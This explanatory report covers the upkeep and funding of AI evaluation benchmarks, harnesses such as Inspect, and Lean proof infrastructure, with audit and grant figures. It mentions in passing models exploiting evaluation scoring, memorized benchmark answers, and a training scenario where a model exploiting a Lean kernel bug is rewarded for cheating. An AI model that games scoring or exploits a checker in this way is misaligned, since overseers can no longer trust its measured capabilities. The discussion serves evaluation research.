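Chance changes scores by similar amounts. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus collected 60,000 attempts at SWE-bench Verified tasks and found that single-run scores varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points. Averaging many runs removes most of that variation but doesn't fix broken tasks.

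Better statistics can make a broken task more misleading. Abbas, Waggoner and Olive (2025), in *Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository of AI Evaluations*, recommend comparing two models task by task, which cancels out differences in task difficulty. If two models each score about 60% on 200 tasks, treating their results as unrelated gives a margin of error of 9.6 points on the difference between their scores. If they get different results on only 30 tasks, comparing task by task cuts the margin to about 5.4 points. A gap caused by broken tasks will then look more convincing.

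### What the audits found

OpenAI helped create SWE-bench Verified in 2024 by having three engineers review each of 1,699 candidate tasks and keeping 500 of them. By early 2026, it suspected that faults in the benchmark were causing models' remaining failures. It had at least six engineers review each of 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. They found serious faults in 59.4% of these tasks, mostly tests that required details missing from the instructions.

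OpenAI picked 138 tasks that its model often failed, so the 59.4% error rate doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. But 59.4% of 138 is 82 tasks, or 16% of the benchmark's 500, so a model that had never seen the answers was unlikely to score above 84%. The best score at the time was 80.9%. Some of that probably came from memorized answers, since GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. Epoch had earlier put the benchmark's error rate at 5% to 10%.

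OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement but withdrew the recommendation less than five months later. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automatic filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. AI agents working with a researcher judged 200 of them broken, while human engineers, with five reviewing each task, judged 249 broken. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the benchmark was broken. The share could be higher, since nobody examined the other 445 tasks as closely.

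The two groups of reviewers differed most over tests that were too weak to catch unfinished work. The engineers chose this as the main problem in 9.4% of all tasks and the agents in 4.1%. Weak tests make a model look more capable than it is, which partly offsets the effect of tests that are too strict. A benchmark can therefore produce a plausible average score while being wrong about many individual tasks.

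Epoch AI later recalled that it had estimated a 7% error rate among FrontierMath's problems at release. In May 2026 an AI-assisted review flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*. A month later Epoch had corrected 135 of the 350 problems and removed another 12, or 42% in total. Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems* reproduces Epoch's statement that scores rose across the board and rankings stayed broadly similar.

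*Benchmarks as Software* (Buchanan, Linderman and Re) reports defects in 28 of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0. Some came from bad instructions or weak scoring, and others appeared after release because software the tasks depended on had changed. After repairs, the scores of 19 agents rose by up to 12 points. The old and new rankings had a correlation of 0.958, where 1 would mean an identical order.

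Model rankings barely changed in the last two audits, presumably because most faults affected every model in much the same way. But an assurance claim depends on what one model can do, and its rank hardly matters. If a lab adds safeguards once a model passes half of a set of dangerous tasks, a 12-point error in the model's score could determine whether the lab adds them.

### Inspect and its maintainers

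| Software | Owner | Known payers | State in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspect | UK AI Security Institute | British government | New versions every week or so |
| Inspect Evals | Generality Labs | British government and small donors in 2025 | Takes code only from approved contributors |
| Language Model Evaluation Harness | EleutherAI | EleutherAI's donors | Last known release in May |
| HELM | Stanford University | Volunteers' own time since June | No new features |
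| Vivaria | METR | METR's donors | METR is replacing it |
| SWE-bench family | Several research groups and companies | A venture firm's grant, and OpenAI for audits | OpenAI recommends neither Verified nor Pro |

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, released its evaluation framework, Inspect, in May 2024. UK AISI's *Releasing AISI's Engineering Playbook* reports more than 240 contributors since then. METR, a non-profit that tests models for dangerous capabilities, has built its testing platform on Inspect, and Epoch AI runs its own evaluations with it. Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, had used its own framework for tens of thousands of test runs. It switched to Inspect after a three-month trial, partly to avoid duplicating others' work, according to Apollo Research's *Apollo is adopting Inspect*.

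Sharing the Inspect harness saves AISI, METR and Apollo money, but it also exposes them to the same errors, as happens when one proof checker copies code from another. If Inspect cut attempts short by mistake, all three could record the same low score, and each might take the others' results as confirmation.

A few people do most of the work on Inspect. In about September 2025, Ecosyste.ms' *inspect-ai* listed 1,613 proposed changes from 155 accounts, and three accounts had opened 1,000 of them. Two of the three carry the name of JJ Allaire, who created Inspect, and account for 41% of the total. These counts measure labour poorly, because a corrected spelling counts as much as a new sandbox and reviewing doesn't count at all. On average, changes were closed within about a day, with one comment for every three changes. Either few of the changes got much review, or a small team discussed them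 somewhere else.

Allaire also founded Meridian Labs, a non-profit for evaluation software. Anthropic describes Inspect as one of Meridian's tools, while UK AISI's *inspect-ai 0.3.271* (2026) still lists the institute as the author. Neither source identifies Meridian's funders, so it is hard to tell how much of Inspect's upkeep the British government still funds. Development has continued since that version came out on 26 September 2026, and eight weeks later Inspect Evals required at least version 0.3.285.

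### A budget for keeping evaluations working

Inspect Evals is a separate collection of ready-made evaluations that run on Inspect. Its finances are unusually well documented because its managers had to ask the public for money. The British charity Arcadia Impact ran the collection under contract to AISI from January 2025. That autumn it asked AISI to increase the project's staff from the equivalent of 1.5 full-time people to 3. AISI had budget constraints, and the new three-month contract of £53,000, which also had to cover 20% value-added tax, paid for the equivalent of 1.2 full-time people.

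Arcadia Impact calculated that it needed at least 68 hours of engineers' time, apparently per week, to answer most bug reports and proposed changes within three days, but it expected to have fewer than 45. It asked for and received $50,000 on Manifund, a website where individuals fund charitable projects. The researcher Neel Nanda gave the last $20,000. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, gave $10,000 from a budget for making grants and argued that a large funder should provide hundreds of thousands or even millions of dollars.

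At that rate, three months with about three staff would cost £90,000, and a full year £360,000, or roughly $490,000 at the exchange rate the appeal implies. That is a tenth or less of Lean FRO's estimated budget. The software's users included AISI, METR and the American government's counterpart to AISI.

Those users complained that some evaluations crashed, while others kept running with a badly configured tool or a model exploiting the scoring, and nobody noticed. Some evaluations stopped working when a widely used data-loading library moved to version 4.0.0. Several users told Arcadia Impact that they did their own quality checks because they didn't trust the shared versions, so they were each repeating part of the upkeep that nobody had funded.

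Money also limits how well the maintainers can check a new evaluation. Abbas and colleagues, who ran the project, ask contributors to show that their version gives results within 5% of the published ones. A full run can be expensive, so contributors often test a random sample costing up to $100, or 10% to 20% of the tasks. If a model's true pass rate is 60%, the rate measured on 50 tasks has a margin of error of nearly 14 points, so the check would often miss a fault that shifts the score by 5 points and would often reject a sound evaluation.

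While AISI paid for maintenance, the foundation Open Philanthropy paid to coordinate groups of volunteers who added new evaluations over five weeks. Each addition then needed maintaining. The collection grew from about 70 evaluations in mid-2025 to more than 200 by June 2026. Generality Labs, a London non-profit, now maintains it. According to its *inspect-evals 0.30.0* (2026), it no longer accepts code from people it has not approved in advance. Anyone else can report a fault and upload records of the failed run. Generality Labs also lets people list evaluations that they host and maintain themselves.

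Individual contributors can have even less secure funding than the project. The engineer Anthony Duong received two grants of $10,000 from Hobbhahn to work on Inspect and worked on it for seven months, five of them unpaid. In that time, maintainers accepted 56 of Duong's changes, and Meridian Labs based two of its packages on the results. Someone counting commits would see seven months of steady work and could not tell that the pay had stopped after two.

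### Harnesses that lost their teams

Stanford University built HELM to test language models on many kinds of tasks in a consistent way. Ecosyste.ms lists 128 people who contributed code, a quarter of them with academic addresses. HELM still went into maintenance mode on 1 June 2026, which means volunteers fix significant bugs when they have time and nobody adds features. HELM's *Maintenance Mode Policy* warns that tests may break as companies withdraw models or change how programs reach them, and advises users to check that a test still works. A university project can attract many contributors through students and short research projects, but few of them have any reason to stay.

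METR built a harness, Vivaria, for its evaluations, but METR's *Vivaria* now recommends Inspect for new projects and says that work on new features is winding down. METR still maintains other software, because running thousands of attempts needs more than a harness. METR's *Hawk* describes a platform that starts the sandboxes on rented computers, manages access to models and stores the results. AISI says that most serious evaluation teams have had to build such systems from scratch, and in 2026 it published its methods and some of the code so that others could reuse them.

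The Language Model Evaluation Harness is older and mostly serves people who test open models, which anybody can download. It belongs to EleutherAI, which began in 2020 as an online group of volunteers and became a non-profit in 2023, with backing from the AI companies Stability AI and Hugging Face, among others. EleutherAI now describes measuring models as one of its main interests. *lm-eval 0.4.12* (2026) shows that upkeep continues and that it can break things for users. Since December 2025, the basic installation has left out the software for running models to make it smaller, so anybody following older instructions has to install that software separately.

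### When the labs pay their examiners

METR depends mainly on donations. According to METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024), the Audacious Project, which gathers money from several philanthropists, raised about $38 million in 2024 for METR and the research institute RAND to develop tests for dangerous capabilities. About $17 million of that was for METR. METR has said it takes no payment from labs for its evaluations, though it has accepted free computing and access to models.

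Epoch AI does work for the companies whose models it tests. Epoch lists three jobs for OpenAI: developing FrontierMath, auditing its data in 2026, and building a program to verify answers to a newer set of unsolved problems. It has also evaluated models for Google DeepMind and xAI, and has advised the European Union's AI Office and the British government. The list gives no prices and may leave out jobs worth less than $30,000.

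An evaluator that hopes for another contract has a reason not to upset the client. It can favor the client without falsifying anything, because many time limits, prompts and task sets are defensible and some suit the client better. The client may also get access that its competitors don't have. OpenAI, for example, has exclusive access to part of FrontierMath, and rivals could reasonably wonder whether that helps its scores.

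FrontierMath also shows how a contract can delay disclosure. Epoch needed OpenAI's permission to reveal that OpenAI had paid for the benchmark. It asked before announcing FrontierMath in November 2024 but received permission only shortly before OpenAI announced its o3 model. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* admits that many of the mathematicians who wrote problems had not known about OpenAI's role. When Epoch announced the partnership, it did not explain who owned the data or who could see it, and had to clarify this later.

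In its defence, Epoch says it now discloses industry sponsorship, seeks full editorial control over what it publishes, and gets most of its money from donations. The donations it lists with amounts total about $50 million since 2022, so losing OpenAI as a client would probably not ruin it. Although Epoch lists many donors, about 96% of that $50 million came from Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), including $22.7 million in October 2026. Coefficient Giving's main funders are Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, who was an early investor in Anthropic. Epoch also invests part of its reserves in AI and semiconductor companies.

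Epoch has since announced errors in 42% of its own problems, which must have been unpleasant and supports its defence to some extent. But the corrections raised the scores of models, including those of the client that had commissioned an audit. Publishing a correction that a client disliked would be better evidence of independence.

A lab has a commercial reason to pay for repairs to a mathematics or coding benchmark that rejects correct answers, because the fault makes its product look worse. OpenAI's first audit of SWE-bench Verified examined only tasks that its own model often failed, which is a good way to find such faults but a bad way to find tests that are too easy to pass. When a benchmark measures whether a model can help to make a weapon, the same kind of fault gives a reassuringly low score, so the lab has little commercial reason to look for it, though its safety staff may want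 to. This is a good argument for having somebody else pay to maintain tests of dangerous capabilities, as AISI and METR's donors do.

Other organisations want more distance from the labs. The non-profit Transluce set out to raise $11 million in a year, arguing that labs have an inherent conflict of interest when they analyse their own models. Kahn (2026) reports in *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* that Miles Brundage has founded AVERI, an institute that campaigns for outside audits of the leading labs. Anthropic accepted part of the argument when it gave Meridian Labs control of Petri, its tool for testing whether models deceive users or cooperate with harmful requests. It said that independence from any lab would make Petri's results more credible. Its announcement doesn't mention funding for Petri's upkeep.

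### New tests attract more money than old ones

The labs' largest joint fund in this area is the AI Safety Fund, which began in late 2023 with over $10 million. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI contributed through their industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, along with several philanthropists. The Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* lists 11 projects, chosen from over 100 proposals, that share more than $5 million. They include benchmarks for AI agents in biology and cybersecurity, but none of the project titles refers to maintaining an existing benchmark or harness. The grant money would pay for three people to maintain Inspect Evals for about ten years.

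The Meridian Institute, which has no connection with Meridian Labs, originally managed the fund independently of the companies. It announced in June 2025 that it was closing, and the Frontier Model Forum, the companies' own industry body, took over. The Forum now decides which outside researchers get the remaining money. It has reserved that money for narrowly defined research projects, and maintenance would not fit easily among them.

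Epoch's list of donors and clients has a similar pattern. Leopold Aschenbrenner, an investor and former OpenAI researcher, gave $200,000 for a pilot of a new benchmark. Schmidt Sciences and Anthropic also paid for pilots, and METR worked with Epoch on a new software engineering benchmark. The only donation marked for improving an existing benchmark is $70,000 from Coefficient Giving for FrontierMath in March 2025. That comes to $200 for each of the 350 problems, which is too little to pay for a full check because a specialist typically needs several hours to solve one problem. Epoch found most of the errors only after AI models could do the first reading. General donations may have paid for some of the later work, but the list doesn't divide them by purpose.

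Checking old tasks is not very expensive for the labs. Creating SWE-bench Verified took about 5,100 reviews by engineers. OpenAI's 2026 audit of it took at least 828, and the human part of the SWE-Bench Pro audit took about 1,430. If each review took an hour and cost $100, which is a guess, the original selection cost about $510,000 and the two audits about $83,000 and $143,000. OpenAI could have afforded the audits a year earlier. Outside funding for the SWE-bench family has mostly paid for new work. For example, *Advancing Open Source AI Through Benchmarks and Bold Experimentation* (Radovanovic and Bornstein, 2025) presents the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz's grant to SWE-bench as part of a programme for projects that measure what the newest models can do.

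Terminal-Bench has made maintenance easier to sponsor by publishing it as a new version, which a sponsor can put its name on much more easily than a set of bug fixes. The fourth version removed eight of the 74 tasks in the third and revised another 20, according to Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 4.0*. The maintainers also reset the time and memory limits, and Terminal-Bench reports that fewer attempts ran out of time. Nearly all of this is maintenance, but the maintainers published it as a numbered release with a new leaderboard. Snorkel AI, which sells data for training and testing models, includes the project in its Open Benchmarks Grants.

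## Whether AI labs neglect work that cannot be checked automatically

Critics say AI labs invest in work that a program can grade and leave the rest to others. In formal proof, the gradable work is finding a proof that the kernel accepts. Other people have to write and review the specifications and definitions, design the checker, and keep it all working for years. Without their work, the kernel's acceptance of a proof means little. Holmstrom and Milgrom's multitask model predicts this pattern, but what labs did in 2026 only partly fits it.

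AI labs almost certainly spend more on work that can be checked automatically, but this does little harm if they pay others to do the rest. Neglect would mean that labs benefit from the other work and can afford it, yet leave it undone or leave it to people they don't pay. They can certainly afford it. According to Digital Journal's *From Carnegie to Claude* (2026), Anthropic has said it would commit 5% of its shares, worth perhaps $70 billion, to a public benefit fund. About 0.25% of that amount would cover the $170 million endowment that could support Lean FRO at its present size.

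### What labs produced in 2026

Dozens of Claude agents wrote Anthropic's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in August. They used Prove2Me, a platform that records which theorems depend on which, so each agent can see what still needs proving. DAPLab (2026), a research group at Columbia University, names four people who built the platform, including Tianyi Peng, who also works for Anthropic. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean* reports that people occasionally commented on priorities but wrote no Lean except the one-line statement of the goal. The finished proof has 29,511 theorems and about 533,000 smaller lemmas.

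OpenAI's October release was broader. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports that OpenAI gave its model about 4,000 problems and sorted the 722 resulting papers into 372 groups. OpenAI estimates in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* that an average result took as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking. About 45% of the papers came with some Lean code, by Xena's count, and the three that OpenAI withdrew had none.

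The third large release concerned software. Smith (2026) reports in *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* that Anthropic worked with Theorem, a formal-methods company, on 123 libraries from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that tests open-source code. According to OpenNET, a program of 18,000 machine instructions needed about 600,000 lines of proof, or roughly 33 lines per instruction. Claude also prepared fixes for hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, including a buffer overflow in libexpat, a widely used library for reading XML files.

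| Code | Proof assistant | Lines | Written by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathlib | Lean | 2.5 million | Over 700 contributors since 2017 |
| Tau Ceti | Lean | Over 3 million | AI agents since July 2026 |
| Fermat's Last Theorem | Lean | 13 million | Claude |
| Riemann hypothesis | Lean | 17 million | Claude and Levent Alpöge |
| General Courtade–Kumar theorem | Lean | Over 50 million | Not stated |
| Proofs for 123 libraries | Rocq | 180 million | Claude |

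Line counts exaggerate the difference because AI systems write long proofs. Hales gives the example of a proof about sphere packing in 24 dimensions. The company Math Inc. generated it in about 500,000 lines, and pruning later cut it to 200,000. If the Fermat proof shrank by the same proportion, it would still be twice the size of Mathlib.

### Kevin Buzzard's four questions

Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, writes the Xena blog. He also holds a five-year grant to formalise Fermat's Last Theorem, according to The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*. In November he proposed four questions for anyone who reads that Lean has checked a theorem. Artificial Wasteland quotes them all. In slightly different words, they are:

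1. Does the formal statement match the one in the paper?
2. Does the code compile?
3. Does the code prove that statement?
4. Does the code exploit a bug in Lean's official kernel?

A program can do most of the work of answering the last three questions, but answering the first usually takes a reader who knows both Lean and the subject. Sonny's *What “Lean-Verified” Means, and What It Does Not* demonstrates the difference with seven tiny Lean files, all of which compile. Five of them appear to prove that 2 + 2 = 5. Automated checks catch three of these, which rely on an added axiom, an unfinished proof and a setting that switches off the kernel. The checks accept the other two. One does its arithmetic in a system with only one number, where 2 + 2 and 5 are equal, and the other redefines the plus sign. The checks also accept a file that calls 1 a prime number, because its definition of a prime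 omits the requirement that it be at least 2. Somebody has to read these three files to find the faults.

Buzzard gives an example from OpenAI's release, a paper that claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, which mathematicians have been trying to settle since 1960. The accompanying Lean code proves the paper's Corollary 5.4, which Buzzard calls an impressive achievement, but it does not prove the conjecture. The code could pass every automated test without supporting the paper's main claim.

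Buzzard found that nobody had systematically asked the four questions about OpenAI's release, although he had no reason to expect any of the code to fail. Anthropic did better with Fermat's Last Theorem, using comparator to confirm that the statement matched the one in Mathlib and nanoda to recheck the proof.

If OpenAI favoured work that can be checked automatically, it should have answered questions two to four and skipped only the first. It may have answered them without publishing the results, since the Lech code is in a folder named for comparator challenges. But Buzzard's impression is that OpenAI published before some formal proofs were complete. If so, haste explains the gaps better than such a preference does.

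Checking the statements would have been cheap. An hour of expert time for each of the 290 results with Lean code would have cost about $54,000 in total at Lean FRO's estimated rate. The hour is a guess, and some statements take far longer. Buzzard mentions a proposed formal statement of the Hodge conjecture that relies on over 10,000 lines of code in addition to Mathlib. But OpenAI could easily have paid for even ten hours per result.

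*Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) shows that OpenAI's Lean proof about the Navier–Stokes equations does not correspond to its written proof. It also proves that resolving the ambiguities in mathematical writing is, in general, harder than the halting problem, which no program can solve. The theorem covers all possible texts, so it doesn't rule out a good translation of a particular paper. The mismatch matters little for an assurance claim, because if the formal statement is right and the proof is valid, the result holds whatever the written proof says. Avigad and colleagues sharply criticise OpenAI's release but see little doubt that its Navier–Stokes solution is correct. The mismatch mostly harms readers who want to understand why the result is true.

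### What the releases cost other people

Anyone who wants to recheck a huge proof has to pay for the computing, and someone has to build checkers that can handle proofs of that size. De Moura warns that Lean's current way of using external checkers does not scale to the largest projects. File size is probably a bigger obstacle than processing time. At the speed con-leche checks Mathlib, it would check 50 million lines in just over half an hour. But the exported proof of the Riemann hypothesis takes up about 3.6 gigabytes per million lines. At that rate, the Courtade–Kumar project would need about 180 gigabytes, and a library of a billion lines would need 3.6 terabytes.

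De Moura has seen proposals for libraries of more than a billion lines, and Hales describes a project in which people are asked to imagine a trillion. Lean FRO's engineers are working on the problem of scale, so its donors are paying to make the labs' releases checkable. This is the clearest cost that the releases impose on others. But mathematicians also want to produce very large proofs, so Lean FRO would have had to do some of this work anyway.

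Human reviewers have less work than one would expect from the line counts. Nobody needs to read a finished proof to trust it, and Anthropic published its Fermat proof in its own repository, so it did not add 13 million lines to Mathlib's queue. Anthropic admits that the code is "not yet in a form Mathlib would accept", and reviewers would face an enormous job only if somebody tried to merge it.

Few people may want to build on Anthropic's Fermat proof. Buzzard told Anthropic that AI-written formal proofs were now robust enough to build on. Some weeks later, he and six other mathematicians wrote in Avigad and colleagues' post that the Fermat code "probably has little ongoing value". The two opinions are compatible, since people can build on valid but awkward code, though most would rather use a library with better definitions. If the mathematicians are right, Anthropic is not neglecting anything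 by leaving the proof unmaintained. The proof has served its purpose, and people can store it with the version of Lean that checked it.

Each proof for the 123 libraries covers one compiled version of a program. When a library's maintainers release a new version, the old proof does not guarantee anything about it, so somebody must generate and check a new one, which may run to hundreds of thousands of lines. The volunteers who maintain such libraries are unlikely to have the budget for that much computing. If nobody pays for new proofs, the assurance will weaken a little with every update.

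Poor definitions also create extra work that no checker detects. *Interactive theorem proving is not adversarially robust* explains that a formal model can be correct and still be very hard to prove anything about. For example, a program that works through a list from one end may be much easier to reason about in a proof assistant than one that starts at the other end. The kernel accepts both versions, so the extra work falls to the next person who uses the harder one.

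### What labs give back

AI labs do some of the work that critics accuse them of neglecting. Google DeepMind runs Formal Conjectures, a public collection of open problems stated in Lean, where someone proposed a 10,000-line statement of the Hodge conjecture. Writing and reviewing such statements is specification work, which no program can fully check. DeepMind benefits because its provers need problems to attempt, but others benefit too. The company also supports CSLib, a computer science library.

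OpenAI's staff and models found several of Lean's kernel faults, and the company hired Epoch AI to audit FrontierMath. OpenAI also took advice on its October release from a group at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton and promised better exposition in future releases. OpenAI, Anthropic and the Simons Foundation are now jointly paying mathematicians to assess AI results, which requires the human judgment that critics say labs undervalue.

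Prove2Me is open to outsiders. In its announcement of the Fermat proof, Anthropic describes a small experiment in which agents on three personal Claude subscriptions formalised another well-known theorem about prime numbers in three days. The company also says it gives researchers free or discounted subscriptions and credits, and offers grants for larger projects that "could include" improving Lean or Mathlib. The announcement invites applications but names no grant of this kind, so it isn't evidence that Anthropic has funded such work. Free access to a model can help maintainers repair broken proofs, but it doesn't pay them for their time.

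Labs that train models on Lean also have a selfish reason to want a sound kernel and accurate statements. Suppose a lab rewards a model for every proof that Lean accepts. If the model finds a soundness bug in the kernel, the training will reward cheating, and the model will learn to cheat more. A badly written statement can cause similar trouble by letting the model earn its reward for proving something trivial. The lab has to report kernel bugs to get them fixed in the version that everybody uses, but it can correct the statements in its training problems privately.

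Labs' staff also use Lean on their own software. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) describes how Boris Cherny, who leads the Claude Code team at Anthropic, had Claude write formal models of one of the company's software kits. This led to 16 proposed bug fixes. Tolmach and Klaus, whose employer sells verification services, call this good news but point out that it doesn't show the software is correct. They argue that as proofs get easier to produce, the difficulty shifts to specifications and to choosing the right model of the program.

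This help is substantial, but most of it comes as separate projects, such as a bug hunt, an audit or a set of workshops. Steady pay for reviewers and maintainers is much harder to find. Lean's sponsor list in October did not include OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. Hiring specialists can help or harm maintenance. Peng's group at Columbia presumably gained from his access to Anthropic's models, but a specialist who joins a lab full time may have less time for a shared library.

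### Which explanation fits best

Free-riding explains why labs give so little to the software they all use. With so many users, each lab can expect somebody else to pay. Lean (2026) lists Google, Microsoft, Amazon and the French AI company Mistral among Lean's industrial users, and counts more than 250,000 installations of its editor extensions. Anthropic's Fermat proof also adapts 106 files, with credit, from two community projects. But free-riding can't explain the gaps in OpenAI's own release, because OpenAI had the most to gain from getting that release right.

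Measurement bias explains the kind of help labs give. A bug in a kernel is easy to demonstrate and count, and labs have helped generously with bug hunts. The bias also fits OpenAI's decision to publish hundreds of results at once when readers might have preferred fewer and clearer ones. Avigad and colleagues praise two earlier works, by OpenAI on the unit distance conjecture and by Anthropic on the zeros of the Riemann zeta function, because they helped people understand the mathematics and other researchers built on them. Labs can therefore do this kind of work when they choose to. Formal Conjectures is also evidence against a strong version of the bias.

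Haste is the best explanation for what went wrong in October. OpenAI promised to add more Lean code later, so if haste was the only cause, the gaps should close with time. Five weeks after the release, Buzzard still counted about 38 results whose Lean code did not state the main theorem. Five weeks is not very long for difficult mathematics, but a label identifying the theorem each file proves would take only minutes to write.

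Labs probably do some work that they keep private. A lab that trains models on formal proofs may have corrected statements and tools that it doesn't want competitors to have. But secrecy is a poor explanation for the lack of known donations, since a lab would gain goodwill by announcing them.

The most charitable explanation is that labs expect AI to do the remaining work soon, so paying people to do it now would be wasteful. Some evidence supports this expectation. Theorem's *lf-lean* describes generators that produce a specification for each task automatically, so a person only has to define the generator once. The company used one to translate code from Rocq to Lean and reports that this was 350 times faster than verifying the translation by hand. AI agents at Artificial Wasteland compared the site's claims with its 26 Lean files and corrected 13 statements that the files did not fully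 support.

In both cases the AI had something to compare its work with. A translation should mean the same as the original, and a sentence on a web page should match the Lean file. The specifications for the 123 libraries likewise came from existing tests. But a company that wants a rule for what its AI agents may do with customers' money may have no earlier text that settles what the rule should be. AI can draft the rule, but people at the company still have to decide whether they agree with it. The expectation is therefore sound for much of the writing and comparing of specifications, but much weaker for deciding what they should require.

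### Con-leche as the hard case

Con-leche complicates both sides' arguments. Claude wrote its correctness proof once Joachim Breitner had settled what the proof should establish. Before July 2026, a critic would have listed designing and verifying a Lean kernel among the jobs that labs leave to others because they need years of expert judgment. Work that seems impossible to grade may become gradable when somebody states the goal precisely, and a lab that had put off paying for this work until 2026 would have saved a lot of money.

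No lab has announced doing this work itself. After the Collatz bug made the need obvious, a lab could have assigned one engineer, with better access to models than Breitner had, and announced the first Lean kernel proven consistent. Under the multitask model, labs should be eager to do work this cheap, checkable and easy to publicise. Free-riding better explains their apparent absence, or perhaps nobody at a lab thought of the work as their job.

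Labs may not have neglected this work. Breitner finished in 11 weeks, so a lab might have started and then stopped, or decided to leave the job to him. Labs may also have helped without saying so, for instance by paying for Breitner's use of Claude. De Moura expects the full verification of lean4lean within a few months, and its credits may show whether a lab was involved.

Con-leche also shows the limits of waiting for AI to make the work cheaper. People used a kernel with an undiscovered soundness bug while the price fell. The cheap version built on years of work that other people had done or paid for, and Claude would have had much less to start from if every funder had waited.

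### Telling neglect from hidden support

A lab's absence from a list of sponsors does not prove neglect, because the lab may give support that nobody has announced. Recipients could settle part of the question by publishing what each company gives them, including staff time and computing power. The public record of code changes would show which lab employees work on Lean or Mathlib, but not which maintainers a lab pays through a grant or a university.

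The condition of a project is often better evidence of maintenance than its accounts. Lean has a new release every month, so anybody with a large enough machine can test whether Anthropic's Fermat proof still compiles with the latest one. If it does after a year of releases, somebody is probably maintaining it. The 123 libraries are a more important test, because each new version of a library needs a new proof. Regular new proofs would show that Anthropic or Theorem is paying for upkeep, whatever they have announced.

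OpenAI's mismatched statements provide the simplest test. Buzzard pointed them out publicly on 12 November, and labelling them correctly would cost OpenAI almost nothing. OpenAI needs no outside donor to do this and has no obvious secret to protect. If it has corrected or labelled the 38 files by the spring of 2027, the cause was probably haste, but if the files are unchanged, neglect will be the best explanation.

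## How funding from labs, governments and foundations compares

None of the leading AI labs appears to give cash directly to Lean, but several pay for open-source security through joint funds. Technology companies have used such funds since the Heartbleed bug of 2014, so the funds have a long enough record to judge.

### What company consortia bought

The Linux Foundation started the Core Infrastructure Initiative within weeks of Heartbleed. Ars Technica reported that 13 companies, including Amazon, Google and Microsoft, had each promised at least $100,000 a year for three years, or $3.9 million in all. Commitments had reached about $5.5 million by 2015, according to eWeek (2015). eWeek also reported that each donor got a seat on the steering committee, a benefit for contributors that Olson would call a selective incentive.

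The initiative paid for two full-time OpenSSL developers and a code audit, and other donations paid for two more developers. The initiative also paid for a meeting, which the Linux Foundation's *Answering the Call for Werner Kochs Everywhere* calls the team's first in 15 years. The members used it to draft policies on releases, coding style and security.

In *The Impact of a Major Security Event on an Open Source Project*, Walden (2020) fitted one trend to the 50 months before Heartbleed and another to the 50 months after it, and looked for a jump between them. Commits, the individual changes that developers record, jumped from about 46 a month to 169, and the number of people making them rose from 7 a month to 21. Between 2014 and 2016 the project fixed 91 vulnerabilities. Only five were in code written after Heartbleed, so the developers were mostly fixing old faults. Most of the improvements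 lasted until at least 2019.

The study can't separate the effects of the money from those of the publicity, because Heartbleed made OpenSSL famous in the same weeks that companies began to donate. The publicity probably attracted most of the new contributors, since 60% of the later authors made only one commit. But four paid developers could review other people's changes and simplify old code, which passing volunteers rarely do. The salaries also seem to have achieved more than the audit, because only one of OpenSSL's vulnerability reports credits the auditors.

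The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), which is also part of the Linux Foundation, took over the initiative's role in 2020. OpenSSF's *2025 Annual Report* (2026) lists 117 member organisations and a governing board of 20 people, 18 of whom work for companies. In 2025 OpenSSF gave $663,248 to 14 of its technical projects, up from $100,000 for five projects the year before. The 2025 average of about $47,000 per project would pay for an audit or some technical writing, but not for a full-time maintainer.

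An associated fund, Alpha-Omega, makes larger grants. Microsoft, Google and Amazon have funded it since February 2022, and by March 2026 it had made more than 70 grants worth over $20 million, an average of roughly $290,000 each. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, says the grants have paid for full-time security engineers, audits and better release tools.

The only accounts of either organisation's results seem to come from the funders and the people they fund. OpenSSF reports 52 fixed vulnerabilities and more than 60 projects helped. Alpha-Omega's *2024 Annual Report* (2025) claims that the fund has established a lasting culture of security, and recipients describe their own results in its *2024 Grantee Outcomes by Investment* (2025). Counts of fixed vulnerabilities are also hard to interpret. OpenSSL, for example, reported more vulnerabilities in the three years from 2014 than in its whole earlier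 history, mainly because people had started looking for them.

In March 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Amazon, GitHub, Google and Microsoft gave a total of $12.5 million to Alpha-Omega and OpenSSF (Linux Foundation, 2026). Amazon gave $2.5 million, and the other six gave an average of $1.7 million each. The money will help maintainers handle the large number of AI-generated security reports, a problem that the labs' own models helped create. In the same announcement, Greg Kroah-Hartman, a senior Linux kernel developer, warned that grants alone would not solve this problem, but he expected OpenSSF to also help overworked maintainers sort the reports.

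### A government that pays for maintenance

Germany's Sovereign Tech Agency grew out of a fund that the economics ministry launched in 2022. The fund signs contracts instead of making gifts. Each contract is worth at least €50,000, runs for 6 to 24 months and specifies the work, which is often maintenance. The contract with curl, the file-transfer tool, covered 122 known bugs. The fund has supported 187 projects.

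*Measuring the Invisible* (Domenech Burin, 2026) is the most careful attempt so far to find out what such money changes. It covers 12 code repositories from four early projects: curl, Fortran, and the package registries for Python and Ruby. The agency picks projects that many others depend on, so comparing them with any unfunded software would be misleading. Domenech Burin therefore used the history of 62 similar but unfunded repositories to estimate how the funded ones would have developed without the money.

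The funded repositories had 144% more commits and 176% more accepted changes than the estimate, but the number of contributors barely changed. The fund therefore seems to have paid for more work from existing contributors, whereas OpenSSL also attracted new ones after its disaster.

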